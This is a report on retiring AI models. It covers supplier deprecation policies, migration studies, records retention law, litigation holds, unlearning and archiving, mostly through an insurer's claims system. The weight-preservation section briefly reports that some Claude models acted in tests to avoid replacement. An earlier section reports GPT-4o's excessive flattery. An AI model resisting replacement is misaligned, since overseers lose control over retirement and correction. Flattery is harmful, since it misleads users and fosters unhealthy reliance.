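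Longer notice may not have satisfied many of these people. Wu found that posting peaked around the final withdrawal in February, which OpenAI had announced in advance, rather than around the August withdrawal, which it had not. The comparison is rough because the movement was better organized by February. But it fits their demands, which were more often about who decides than about the timetable.

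Earlier research on Soulmate, a companion app that closed, helps explain the strength of feeling. Lai and Wu both describe a study by Banks (2024), who found that some users saw the closure as a technical deletion and others as a death. Users who thought their companion could move to another service tried to recreate it there, while those who thought it belonged to Soulmate were more likely to grieve for it as permanently lost. A company closing such a service could therefore help some users by letting them export their conversations and the companion's settings, though others would not see the copy as the same companion.

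### The case for retiring it anyway

Users' affection for a model doesn't prove that it is good for them. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) describes GPT-4o as known for its people-pleasing style, and OpenAI had already rolled back one update in April 2025 for excessive flattery. If a model encourages unhealthy reliance, that reliance is part of the reason users protest so strongly when it is removed.

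In *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, Keeman and Keeman (2026) tested the common complaint that newer models had lost their empathy. They ran 14 scripted conversations, on subjects such as grief, panic attacks and self-harm, five times each with three OpenAI models. An automated system scored the 2,100 replies from 1 to 10.

| Average score | GPT-4o | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.83 |
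| Detecting a crisis | 8.41 | 9.20 |
| Avoiding unsafe advice | 9.70 | 9.28 |

The difference in empathy was not statistically significant, but the other two differences were. In a conversation with a child who was self-harming, GPT-4o scored 3.6 for detecting the crisis in the early turns, while GPT-5-mini never fell below 7.8. But in the conversation about panic attacks, GPT-4o scored 9.68 for avoiding unsafe advice and GPT-5-mini scored 7.64.

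The newer model detected danger better but gave riskier advice, and the combined safety scores did not differ significantly. The study is limited because it tested GPT-5-mini, which is the smallest model of its generation and not the one most GPT-4o users moved to, and because it used the API instead of ChatGPT. The automated empathy scores are all close to 9, so they may not capture differences that people feel after months of conversation.

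Even so, missing a child's self-harm is a serious fault and a good reason not to let GPT-4o handle such conversations. OpenAI had a narrower remedy than retirement. In September 2025 it confirmed that ChatGPT could move sensitive conversations to another model, regardless of which one the user had chosen. If that worked reliably, the rest of the withdrawal could go more slowly. But moving conversations was also unpopular. About a fifth of the posts containing demands in Wu's study opposed this or similar changes to the model's behaviour.

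The two withdrawals were 190 days apart. If OpenAI had announced in August that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT in February, users would have had about six months to prepare, and businesses would not have lost a working tool overnight. OpenAI could have made the date provisional and postponed it if its later models weren't good enough by then.

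## When the supplier retires the model

A customer can't postpone a supplier's shutdown the way the Pentagon could extend its own deadline for removing Claude. OpenAI chose when ChatGPT's users lost GPT-4o, and businesses that build software on a supplier's model are in much the same position.

If the language model that reads the insurer's documents is installed on the insurer's own computers, it will keep working after its developer stops supporting it, and the insurer can replace it when convenient. A hosted model runs on the supplier's computers, and the insurer's software sends it requests through an API, an interface that lets one program call another. After the shutdown date those requests fail, and without a fallback all 4,200 of the day's claims would wait. The insurer can't keep the old version or roll back to it because it never had a copy of the weights.

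Suppliers retire models partly to save money. Anthropic says the cost and complexity of keeping models available grow roughly in proportion to the number of models it serves. It has promised to preserve the weights of its publicly released models, but customers can't send requests to a model in storage.

### How much notice suppliers give

A deprecation is the supplier's announcement that it will withdraw a model, and the shutdown comes later. Google uses "deprecation" and "shutdown" this way, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI killed my favorite AI model*, while Anthropic calls the second step "retirement". The table compares the terms OpenAI published in mid-November 2026 with those in Anthropic's *Model deprecations* and with Google's, as summarized in Kim's *When the Model Retires* (2026).

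| Supplier | Ordinary models | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | At least six months' notice | At least three months for specialized variants and image models, and as little as two weeks for previews |
| Anthropic | At least 60 days' notice for publicly released models | Partner-run cloud services set their own dates |
| Google | An "earliest" shutdown date, with the exact date fixed later | At least two weeks for previews |

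OpenAI may give less notice when safety or compliance requires it. It also says some developers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity and keep using a model after its shutdown.

These minimums can change while a customer depends on them. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Model Deprecations* generally promised six months' notice and no retirement for at least a year after launch. Anthropic gave 189 days' notice for Claude Opus 3 in 2025, but has given 60 to 62 days for every retirement announced since December 2025. It still publishes the earliest date it might retire each active model. For Claude Haiku 4.5 that date was October 15, 2026, so Anthropic could now announce its retirement at any time.

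OpenAI also added image models to the three-month category in its *Deprecations* after August, and by mid-November GPT Image 2 had received three months' notice. On October 14, OpenAI gave 92 days' notice for the remaining API versions of GPT-4o and for GPT-4.1. Neither seems to fit any of the categories with shorter notice, and OpenAI does not explain the difference.

Notice of a retirement may come from a company other than the model's supplier. DigitalOcean, which resells access to models, gives 14 days' notice before it removes one, although it may follow the original supplier's schedule for commercial models. Some customers don't know how they depend on the model. In *Deprecation Notice*, a thread on the help forum of the software company Zoho, a customer who had connected OpenAI to a Zoho product posted OpenAI's shutdown email and asked what it meant for them.

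### How developers respond to a shutdown

Kim searched public repositories (projects) on the code-sharing site GitHub for commits (recorded code changes) that mentioned both a retired model and a word such as "deprecated" or "migrate". The search covered 2024 to September 2026 and found 22,555 commits in 17,703 repositories.

Of these commits, 5,139 matched a retirement by OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and 3,933 concerned something the supplier had already shut down. Kim compared the dates of those commits with the shutdown dates. Two graduate researchers separately read a random sample of 300 matched commits, split evenly among the three suppliers and between commits made before and after shutdown. They agreed closely on most questions and judged only 62% of the sample to be real migrations. The rest included updates to lists of models and changes that only mentioned a model's name.

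False matches were more common before shutdown than after it, so Kim adjusted for them. This raised the share of migrations that came after shutdown from 72% to an estimated 82% (95% confidence interval 79 to 84). The median migration came 39 days after shutdown. Of the migrations after shutdown, only 9% came within a week of it and 55% within three months.

Kim's abstract describes these late migrations as coming after the application had started failing, but the sample shows this for only some of them. Among real migrations after shutdown, the coders classed 40% as repairs to a system in use, 45% as planned changes with no mention of a failure, and 14% as tidying of model lists. If those proportions hold generally, about a third of all migrations (40% of 82%) were late repairs.

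The true share could be higher, since developers don't always describe the fault they are fixing. The coders also read the same number of commits for each supplier, but Anthropic's retirements, which had the most breakage, make up the largest part of the full set. The data therefore seem consistent with any share from a third to four-fifths.

The search probably overrepresents late changes. One of its terms was "model_not_found", an error that developers see after a shutdown. Developers who switch early to get a better model have less reason to name the old one, and Kim excluded commits made more than 30 days before the announcement. On the other hand, the search misses applications that broke and nobody repaired.

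The timing is better evidence that many applications did break. In the week after each of three Anthropic shutdowns, developers made 25 times as many of these changes as in a typical week of the preceding eight. Routine tidying is unlikely to cluster right after shutdowns.

Public repositories also include hobby projects and old demonstrations, whereas an insurer has customers who will complain if its system fails. Kim found nearly the same late share among projects with no stars (GitHub's bookmarks) and those with more than 100, but stars measure popularity and aren't a good measure of whether a business depends on the code. The 82% is therefore a poor forecast for company systems. Companies can still make the same mistakes. For example, a supplier may email the retirement notice to the account that created an access key, which may belong to a contractor who has left.

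### Does longer notice help?

In Kim's clearest contrast, Anthropic gave about 60 days' notice, while OpenAI gave one year's notice for its Assistants API. The table lists selected retirements, and Kim had not adjusted its shares for false matches.

| Retirement | Notice in days | Migrations after shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 60 | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 62 | 79% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 62 | 97% |
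| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 114 | 98% |
| GPT-4 Turbo preview | 181 | 59% |
| GPT-4 vision preview | 183 | 97% |
| Assistants API | 365 | 14% |

In Kim's regression, the odds of a late migration are about three-quarters lower when the notice period is 2.7 times as long. If 90% of migrations were late after 60 days' notice, this would imply that about 67% would be late after six months' notice and 44% after a year's.

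The result is less certain than one would expect from thousands of commits, because all commits about the same retirement had the same notice. When Kim compared 13 retirements, the correlation was −0.53 (p = 0.06), which just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. The pattern in the table is also uneven, since two retirements with about six months' notice had late shares of 59% and 97%.

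Only one retirement had a year's notice, and it was for an interface for building assistants, not a model. Developers had to rewrite their code to leave it, which encourages planning, while many model changes only require a new model name in the code. The 14% is also far below the 44% expected from the regression, so something other than notice probably contributed to the low figure.

A firm date may also matter. In early March 2026, Google moved the shutdown of Gemini 2.0 Flash from March 31 to June 1. Migrations away from the model held at 23 to 29 a week from February through July, with no spike before either date or after the shutdown. Kim can't tell whether Google switched the model off gradually or whether few of these projects still needed it.

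More notice is worth having because it gives customers time to test a replacement properly. The study doesn't show that more notice would get customers who ignore notices to read them.

### How much work a migration takes

Kim used the changed code to sort applications into four types. The figures are medians.

| Type of application | Files changed | Lines added |
|---|---|---|
| Sends prompts only | 2 | 6 |
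| Uses tools or agents | 5 | 63 |
| Searches stored documents | 7 | 155 |
| Uses a fine-tuned model | 14 | 693 |

A fine-tuned model is one that the customer has trained further on its own examples. That training doesn't carry over to a new model, so the customer has to repeat it. The ranking of the last three types is uncertain, because all three needed between 224 and 411 lines in the small sample that people checked. The line counts also leave out testing, which would probably take the insurer most of the time.

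Developers edited source code in 94% of migrations. Kim takes this as evidence that they had hard-coded the model's name (written it into the program instead of a settings file). The true rate of hard-coding could be a little lower, because some developers may have kept their settings in a code file. In 26% of migrations, they had to change the name in at least three files.

The coders found silent failures in 14 of 180 real migrations. In these, the application caught the error and carried on with an apology, an empty result or a made-up answer. One program for identifying dog breeds labelled every dog a golden retriever. In the claims system, a failed request might produce a blank page of text, and the next program could treat this as a claim with no evidence and refuse it.

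### The shutdown of October 23, 2026

On April 22, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would shut down a group of older models on October 23, giving users 184 days' notice. The list in OpenAI's August documentation has 17 entries, six of them for fine-tuned versions. It includes GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, o1, o3-mini and o4-mini. Kim calls it the largest deprecation notice to date, but finished collecting data before the shutdown.

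The shutdown appears to have gone ahead on time. *Fim de uma era* (Batista, 2026), published in Brazil's BIT magazine on October 27, reported that OpenAI had withdrawn the models on October 23. By mid-November, OpenAI had removed them from its list of upcoming shutdowns.

The number of applications that broke is unknown, and Batista gives no count. OpenAI's *Changelog* records the end of the Assistants API in August but has no October entry for the models. In the deprecations section of OpenAI's developer forum, no thread title up to mid-November reports an outage on October 23, although several are complaints about other retirements.

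The six months' notice and the age of the models may have kept the damage small. But a silent failure wouldn't prompt a forum post, and some owners may not have noticed one yet, since only 27% of late fixes in Kim's data came within a month of shutdown.

Switching to the recommended replacement didn't always give customers much more time. OpenAI told users of GPT Image 1 to switch to GPT Image 2, which it now plans to shut down on February 10, 2027. A customer who switched on October 23 would have to switch again within 110 days. OpenAI listed no replacement for its video model Sora 2, which it scheduled for shutdown in September.

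### Preparing for the next shutdown

The insurer can estimate whether it could move in time. The table uses invented durations in calendar days and assumes that the insurer does the steps one after another.

| Work | Unprepared | Prepared |
|---|---|---|
| Get the notice to the right person | 7 | 1 |
| Find every use of the model | 10 | 1 |
| Build a test set | 10 | 0 |
| Revise the prompts and test the replacement | 10 | 10 |
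| Run both models side by side through a month-end | 30 | 30 |
| Move claims in stages | 15 | 15 |
| **Total** | **82** | **57** |

With 60 days' notice, the prepared insurer finishes three days early and the unprepared one finishes 22 days late. If the reserve staff had to cover those 22 days, they would build up a backlog of 61,600 claims and need another 44 days to clear it. In practice, the unprepared insurer would probably cut the side-by-side run from 30 days to eight and use a less thoroughly tested model to handle claims.

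**A register of shutdown dates** saves the most time. For each model, it should give:

- the exact name, including the date in it if there is one
- the company that provides access, which may be a reseller
- the programs and keys that use the model, taken from the dependency map
- the shutdown date, or the earliest possible date if the supplier hasn't announced one
- the replacement, and the earliest date on which the supplier might retire that too

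Suppliers' tools can help fill it in. Anthropic lets customers export their usage by key and model, and OpenAI's API can return a model's shutdown date, so a program can check the date every day. Suppliers' notices are sometimes confusing. In *Clarification needed*, a customer asked whether OpenAI was withdrawing only a dated version of GPT-5 mini or the general name as well. OpenAI's list now includes both. In *The model gpt-4o-audio does not exist*, a forum user pointed out that OpenAI's notice used a model name that didn't exist.

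**Alerts** should go to at least two people and a shared mailbox, and should repeat until someone accepts the task. Anthropic emails only customers with active deployments on its own API and tells users of cloud platforms to check the dates themselves. Kim suggests an automatic check that blocks a software release if it uses a model close to retirement. That would help with code that developers change often, but an application that nobody has changed for a year needs a scheduled check.

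**Keeping model names in settings** lets engineers change them in one place. It also makes it easy to block the old name for an hour, as an announced outage, a few weeks before the shutdown. Engineers can also enter a nonexistent model name in a test copy of the claims system, which should then raise an alarm and hold claims. If it refuses them instead, the engineers have found a silent failure before customers encounter it.

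A standing test set might contain 400 past claims with agreed answers. If the old model gets 2% wrong and the replacement 5%, the test will show about eight errors for the old model and 20 for the replacement. Testers should also check which claims the two models answer differently, because even if the replacement also makes only eight errors, they may all affect one group of customers.

The test should run the whole system, since changing the model's name to the new one may not be enough. GPT-6 Astra, for example, rejects custom values for temperature, a setting that controls how varied a model's answers are. Other faults produce no error message. In *Gpt-4o-mini-tts-2025-12-15 still truncates final sentences; 2025-03-20 is being deprecated*, a business user reported that the newer version of a speech model often cut off the last sentence even though the request appeared to succeed.

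**A second supplier** is useful only if the insurer has already tried it on real claims. Few developers change supplier when a model retires. In Kim's study, developers moved to another supplier in 8% of the migrations that named a new model, and added a second supplier in a further 16%.

Some applications use an abstraction layer, software that lets the same code call models from several suppliers. Migrations were late about as often with an existing layer (70%) as without one (72%). Developers added a median of 20 lines where a layer already existed and eight where there was none, which doesn't support Kim's claim that a layer makes the fix smaller. Larger applications may be more likely to have a layer, so the comparison doesn't refute the claim either. A layer can send requests to a new model, but somebody still has to know the retirement date and test the new model's decisions.

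Experience didn't help much either. Among 85 projects that went through at least two retirements, the share of late migrations was 73% both the first time and afterwards, although fixes came sooner in later retirements.

**The contract** can protect the insurer from changes to a supplier's published policy. Useful terms include:

- at least 180 days' notice for as long as the contract lasts, including from a reseller
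- notices to two addresses that the insurer chooses
- an option to keep the old model for some extra months at an agreed price
- a way to export prompts, logs and fine-tuning data before access ends
- release from spending commitments if the replacement fails the insurer's tests

A supplier will want an exception to the notice period for safety withdrawals, and should have one, because nobody should have to keep a dangerous model running. The insurer can still ask for immediate warning and an explanation. Extra months of notice cost the supplier money, since it must keep computers running for an old model, and a small customer may not have enough bargaining power to get them. An insurer in that position should plan for the shortest notice the supplier's terms allow and avoid preview models for claims. It also needs reserve staff who are in practice, because a safety withdrawal could come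 with almost no notice.

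## What to keep and what to delete

Once an insurer has lost or retired a claims model, the model's records are the main way to find out why it refused a particular claim. A customer who contests the refusal needs them, and a court, a regulator or an engineer looking for the cause of a fault may also need them. But the records also contain medical reports, bank details and photographs of people's homes. Privacy law limits how long the insurer may keep them, and they could be stolen while it does.

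The insurer has to decide item by item what to keep and what to delete, because a prompt and a medical report carry very different risks.

| Item | Reason to keep it | Reason to delete it | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Engineers can rerun a disputed claim | They may contain personal data that the model memorized, and a thief could use them | Head of claims with the security team, or the supplier if it hosts the model |
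| Code | It shows how a score became a refusal | It may contain passwords or reveal weaknesses | Head of engineering |
| Prompts | They show what instructions the model had that day | They may quote real customers' cases | Head of engineering |
| Training data | Investigators can trace an error to its source | It holds personal data on a large scale, perhaps without valid consent | Privacy officer |
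| Inputs and outputs | They show what the model received and what it decided | They include medical and financial details | Head of claims with the privacy officer |
| Logs | They show which version acted, when, and who intervened | Names and pieces of documents end up in them | Security team with the privacy officer |
| Explanations | They show the reason that the customer received at the time | They repeat personal details | Head of complaints |
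| Credentials | They show who and what had access | A working one lets an intruder in | Security team |

The insurer's lawyer should be able to pause any of these deletions immediately, because the insurer can still delete a file later but can't recover destroyed evidence.

The insurer also has options between keeping and deleting. It can move old claims to a store that only a few people can open, or remove names and addresses from the claims it uses for testing. Removing these details makes people harder to identify, but the date and village of a house fire may still be enough to identify the family.

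### Recording access without keeping passwords

The insurer's archive can record who had access to the retired system and leave out the working passwords, although NIST lists them among the things to preserve. An engineer who revives the system can create new accounts with the same permissions.

The archive should list each account's name and permissions, the person or program that used it, and when it was created, last used and cancelled. The security team should record these details before cancelling the account, because some services delete the list of permissions along with it.

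The archive can also hold a fingerprint of each key, a short code that software computes from the key and that is practically impossible to reverse. If a key turns up in a leak two years later, the security team can compute its fingerprint and look up which account it opened. This is safe for the long random keys that programs use but less safe for passwords people choose, because an attacker can fingerprint millions of guesses and look for a match.

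An encrypted archive is useless without its key, so the insurer should keep the key and store it away from the archive, preferably so that two people have to act together to use it. Encryption also makes deletion easier. If each year's records have their own key, the insurer can destroy that key when the retention period ends, making every encrypted copy unreadable, including those on backup tapes.

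### Retention periods in European law

The EU AI Act sets separate minimum retention periods for documents and logs, and both apply only to high-risk systems. Under *Article 18*, providers must keep certain documents available to national authorities for ten years after the system goes on the market or into service. These include the technical documentation, the records of the quality management system and the declaration that the system conforms to EU law. Each EU country must also set conditions for keeping the documents available if the provider goes bankrupt.

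Logs have a much shorter minimum retention period. The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. According to activeMind.legal's *Article 19*, providers must keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for deployers. Other laws, particularly data protection law, can change this minimum. Financial institutions keep the logs as part of their records under financial services law.

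Under the European Union's July amendments, these duties begin in December 2027 or August 2028, like the duties to stop a system.

The two periods also start at different times. Suppose a provider puts a system on the market in January 2028 and retires it in January 2036. The provider must keep the documents until January 2038, but the minimum retention period for the last day's logs ends in July 2036. An authority that investigates in 2037 could therefore learn how the provider designed the system but find no record of what the system decided. These articles don't require anyone to keep the model itself.

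The claims model would probably not count as high-risk, but six months would be too short a time to keep its records anyway. If customers can sue for six years, the insurer needs six years of decision records, or about 9.2 million decisions. At 200 kilobytes of text each, they take up 1.8 terabytes, which fits on one ordinary disk, so the cost of storage is a poor reason to delete them.

Privacy is a good reason to delete personal data. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) sets no general retention period. Article 5 allows an organization to keep personal data in identifiable form only for as long as the purpose of the processing requires. People can ask for erasure under Article 17, and the organization normally has a month to respond. It can refuse if it needs the data to meet a legal obligation or to bring or defend a legal claim.

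The insurer can probably keep the file of a customer who is disputing a refusal, even if the customer asks for its deletion. It would have trouble justifying a second copy in an engineer's test database. Possible future usefulness doesn't count as a purpose, so the insurer should write down a reason and an end date for each kind of record.

European law also gives the insurer a reason to keep explanations. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the EU's Court of Justice held that a person subject to an automated credit assessment can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used. An organization will struggle to provide one if it has deleted the retired system's prompts and thresholds.

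### Finding every copy

Deleting a customer's document is hard because an AI system makes many copies of it. Demir (2026), in *Your AI System Needs a Deletion Path*, gives the example of a contract that a user uploads for a summary. The original goes into file storage, its text into a database, and passages from it into a search index. The summary stays in the conversation history. A monitoring tool may record the prompt and the answer, a cache may store the answer again, and backups may hold all of it. If the user clicks "delete" and the software removes only the original, the rest remains.

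Demir, a technology consultant, recommends giving every copy a reason, an owner and an expiry rule. To test deletion, engineers upload a document, process it, delete it and then inspect each store. Asking the model whether it remembers the document isn't enough, because a search can miss text that is still there. It is easy to overlook that a background job may recreate the search entries after the deletion, or that a restored backup may bring back everything erased at customers' request. The insurer needs to keep a list of completed deletions and reapply them after every restoration.

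Retrieval also needs testing. The IAPP, an association for privacy professionals, reports that most mid-sized companies have retention policies but often can't show that these cover their AI systems or that anyone knows how to retrieve the logs. The insurer could pick ten refusals from the previous year and time how long it takes to produce each complete record.

### The order to preserve ChatGPT's logs

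A litigation hold suspends normal deletion because the records may be evidence in a lawsuit. In US federal courts, the duty to preserve evidence begins when an organization can reasonably expect a lawsuit, which may be long before anyone files one. An insurer that discovers a thousand wrongful refusals probably already has this duty.

The best-known legal hold on AI records came from a copyright case. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in late 2023 over the use of its articles to train their models, and other news organizations joined it, according to ABC News' *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (2026). The plaintiffs wanted ChatGPT's logs as possible evidence of how it used their work. But OpenAI was still deleting chats as usual, generally within 30 days of a user's request.

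On May 13, 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI, in *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig*, to preserve and segregate all output logs that it would otherwise delete from then on. The order applied even if a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law required it. According to Maatman, Donoho and Ryan, in *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*, Wang declined a few days later to narrow the order because it was premature to do so.

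OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) called the demand sweeping and said it conflicted with OpenAI's promises to users. The hold covered ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans and most use of the API. It did not cover the Enterprise and Edu plans, or API customers with a "zero data retention" agreement, whose prompts and answers OpenAI never stores. OpenAI kept the held data in a separate system that only a small legal and security team could open.

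On October 9, 2025, the court approved a negotiated agreement that ended the general hold as of September 26, after 136 days. OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already set aside, except those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, and to go on preserving data from certain accounts. OpenAI describes the remaining data as dating from April to September 2025. The April start probably reflects the 30-day delay, since chats that users deleted in mid-April would still have existed on the day of the order.

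The dispute then moved from preserving logs to handing them over. In November 2025, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 20 million logs with identifying details removed, and in December she refused to reconsider, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025). Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that in March 2026 she added 88 million logs from before OpenAI introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT from repeating protected text.

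In July 2026 the news organizations asked for sanctions. Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports that they accused OpenAI of deleting conversation logs and hiding for two years that it had tools to search them. OpenAI replied in August that the news organizations were trying to "rewrite history" and avoid having to prove their case, according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026).

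A hold on everything was hard on users who had deleted private conversations and had no part in the dispute. A random sample from the start might have served the court nearly as well, at least for showing how often ChatGPT reproduced articles. But Wang had no agreed sample in May 2025, and logs were being deleted every day. A broad hold that the parties narrow later seems less risky, provided they do narrow it, which took almost five months in this case.

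Maatman and colleagues, lawyers who advise companies, recommend building systems that can pause deletion by user, region or product. An insurer that can pause deletion only for the whole company will have to keep millions of irrelevant records when one group of customers sues. Zero data retention offers some protection from lawsuits involving the supplier, because the supplier has no records to preserve. The insurer must then keep complete logs itself, because nobody else will have them.

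### Orders to delete a model

Authorities can also order deletion. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has made several companies delete models or algorithms along with the data used to build them.

| Company | What the FTC alleged | What the company had to delete |
|---|---|---|
| Everalbum (2021) | It misled users of its photo app about facial recognition and kept photos from closed accounts | Those photos, and the facial recognition models it had developed with users' photos |
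| WW International and Kurbo (2022) | They collected children's data through a weight-loss app without parents' permission | The data and any algorithms derived from it |
| Ring (2023) | It let staff view customers' private videos and trained algorithms on videos without consent | Models and algorithms derived from videos it had reviewed unlawfully |
| Rite Aid (2023) | Its facial recognition wrongly flagged shoppers as likely thieves | The images and any algorithms developed from them |
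| Avast (2024) | It sold browsing data after promising to protect users' privacy | The data it had passed to its subsidiary Jumpshot, and algorithms derived from it |

A company that gave up the data but kept the model would lose little, because the model would already contain most of the data's value. Rohit Chopra, then an FTC commissioner, called the Everalbum order a course correction because earlier settlements had let companies keep such models. In Europe, the European Data Protection Board's *Opinion 28/2024* lists erasing a model among the measures that national authorities can impose when a developer trained it unlawfully.

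These five companies used models for narrow purposes. An order to delete a large general-purpose model would cost its developer far more and would disrupt every business that had built on it, so regulators might hesitate to issue one.

To comply with such an order, the insurer would have to know which models had learned from the data. If its customers never agreed to the use of their medical reports, the order could cover the claims model and perhaps the fraud model, which was trained on the claims model's scores. If a litigation hold applied to the same material, the insurer's lawyers would have to take the conflict to the court or the regulator before anyone deleted anything.

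### Can a model forget?

Regulators order the deletion of models because deleting the training data doesn't change a model already trained on it. During training, each example slightly adjusts the model's weights, and later examples adjust the same weights again, so the final weights mix the influence of every example. No group of weights reflects only one customer's data, so engineers can't find and remove that data's influence.

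The certain remedy is to train the model again without the customer's data. *Machine Unlearning* (2021), by Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, describes a way to do this with less computation. Engineers split the training data into parts, train a separate model on each part, and combine the models' answers. To remove one customer's data, they retrain only the model that was trained on it.

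With ten equal parts, one erasure request requires about a tenth of the usual training. But if the insurer handles 20 requests together and they are spread randomly across the parts, about nine of the ten will need retraining. A model that learns from only a tenth of the data may also be less accurate.

Large language models are too expensive to retrain for each request. Researchers have therefore tried approximate unlearning, in which they train the finished model a little further so that it stops producing the unwanted material. Such a model may have lost the information or only learned not to reveal it, and tests suggest that the second is common:

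- *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024), by Zhang, Wang and colleagues, stored the weights of unlearned models with less precision, a routine way to save memory. For methods designed to protect the model's other abilities, the models retained 21% of the supposedly forgotten knowledge at full precision, and 83% after the compression.
- Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, retrained unlearned models on some of the forgotten facts and then asked about other forgotten facts. The models regained 88% of their original accuracy. Since the retraining did not include the answers, the information must have still been in the weights.
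- *MUSE* (2024), by Shi, Lee and colleagues, compared eight methods. Most reduced the model's ability to repeat the text, but only one avoided a serious privacy leak, in which an outsider could tell that the text had been in the training data.

These tests are two years old, and newer methods may do better, but the tests show what a supplier should have to demonstrate. Refusing to name a customer is the easiest test for a model to pass. The insurer should also ask whether the model still refuses after compression and further training.

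Even a successful test doesn't prove that unlearning took place. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2022) shows that training with or without a particular example can produce the same weights. An auditor therefore needs both the model and a record of how the engineers trained it. Because the claims-scoring model is small, the insurer should simply retrain it and keep that record.

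### Running an archived model years later

A model's weights are easy to store. At two bytes each, 70 billion weights take up 140 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. To run the model in five years, engineers also need the rest of the release, including the thresholds and the code that prepares each claim. They need the exact versions of the operating system and software libraries, and suitable processors. A saved copy of the software environment includes the libraries but not the hardware. If the right graphics chips are no longer made, engineers may have to run the model slowly on ordinary processors, which is acceptable for a handful of disputed claims.

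The search index needs more thought, because it changes daily as new claims arrive. To rerun a refusal from March, engineers need the passages the model received in March. Saving the retrieved passages with each decision is cheaper than saving the whole index every night.

The insurer should also archive its 400 test claims with the model's answers, and run each claim several times to measure how much the answers vary. If the decision changes between runs on only eight of the 400, but the revived model disagrees with its old answers on 40, something in the software or hardware has changed, and the model's decision on a disputed claim is not very reliable. Reviving the model every year would reveal such problems while people who remember the system still work there.

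The revived model should run without a connection to the letter service or the payments system, because otherwise a test in 2031 might send a customer a refusal letter.

### When only the supplier has the model

A customer of a hosted model can keep its own prompts, the model's answers, the settings and the exact model name, but not the weights. *Verification-Time Dependency on a Disappearing Evaluator* (Ku and Siddiqui, 2026) examines how this affects later reviews. Siddiqui collected data on 22 model retirements by three suppliers and found a median of 16.4 months between release and retirement. The AI Act's ten-year retention period for documents is about seven times as long.

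Ku and Siddiqui separate three questions that a reviewer might ask. In the claims example, these are what the system decided, what information and rules it used, and what it would have decided if the policy's start date had not been blank. A reviewer can answer the first two from good records, but usually needs the model to answer the third. The third question often matters most to a customer who says a single error caused the refusal.

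A newer model is a poor substitute for the old one. Siddiqui had given four models the same 50 cases to approve or decline, and Ku used the results to compare two older models with the replacements recommended by their host, Groq. When GPT-OSS 120B replaced Llama 3.3 70B, the decision changed in 19 of the 50 cases, or 38% (95% confidence interval 26 to 52). The old model approved 23 cases and the new one only six. In the other pair, the decision changed in 64% of cases, but that old model had approved 49 of the 50, so almost any stricter model would have decided many cases differently.

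The 38% is a rough figure. Ku made the comparison after the experiment was over, and the sample is small. The newer models also had a higher limit on answer length and a setting for reasoning effort, which may explain some of the difference. The result still supports the modest conclusion that a refusal by the replacement is weak evidence of whether the old model would have refused.

Siddiqui also ran each model three times on every case, with the temperature at zero to make the answers as repeatable as possible. The decisions varied in only 2 of 100 combinations of model and case for each pair of models. The wording of the written reasons varied more often, in 40 of 100 combinations for the Llama models and 24 of 100 for GPT-OSS. Different wording can express the same reason, but the insurer can't rely on a revived model to reproduce the explanation a customer received, so it has to save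 the original.

The notice period before a shutdown is the customer's last chance to test the model. If the insurer has 300 open disputes, it can run each claim ten times unchanged and ten times with the disputed fact corrected. That takes 6,000 requests, which is less than a day and a half of normal volume. This won't help with disputes that arise later. The insurer might get a little more time by using the model through another service. Google Cloud, for example, kept Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku available after Anthropic retired them from its own services on February 19, 2026.

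An open-weight model has a clear advantage for decisions that people are likely to contest years later, because its users can keep a copy. For example, anyone who used Llama 3.3 or GPT-OSS through Groq could have downloaded one.

### Suppliers that preserve old weights

In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promises to preserve the weights of its released models, and of models in significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. It will also interview each model before retirement and record any preferences the model expresses about future models.

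Anthropic gave several reasons. Some users value particular models, and researchers can still learn from old ones. In tests, some Claude models had acted to avoid being replaced, and Anthropic hoped models would do this less if retirement were less final. It also wanted to take precautions in case models have interests that matter morally.

xAI has taken a different approach by publishing the weights of older models, including Grok 2.5 in August 2025. Publication lets outsiders rerun a model without the company's help, but the company can't recall the copies.

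Anthropic's promise keeps the option open but gives customers no right to use it. A court might order a supplier to run a preserved model, but an insurer with one disputed claim is unlikely to get such an order. It could instead ask for a contract term requiring the supplier to rerun a limited number of saved requests on a retired model, for a fee, within a set number of years. The price might be high, because the supplier would have to keep the old software working as well as preserve the weights. Before signing, the insurer should ask to see such a rerun on a model the supplier has already retired.

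## Correcting past decisions and returning to service

Switching the model off doesn't reverse its wrongful refusals. The insurer's archived records may show which claims were affected, but each claim stays refused until somebody reopens it, and the customer's time to appeal may run out first. The fraud model has also been trained on the wrongful refusals, the finance team has used them to estimate payouts, and a supervisor who saw many refused roof claims may have told staff to treat such claims with suspicion.

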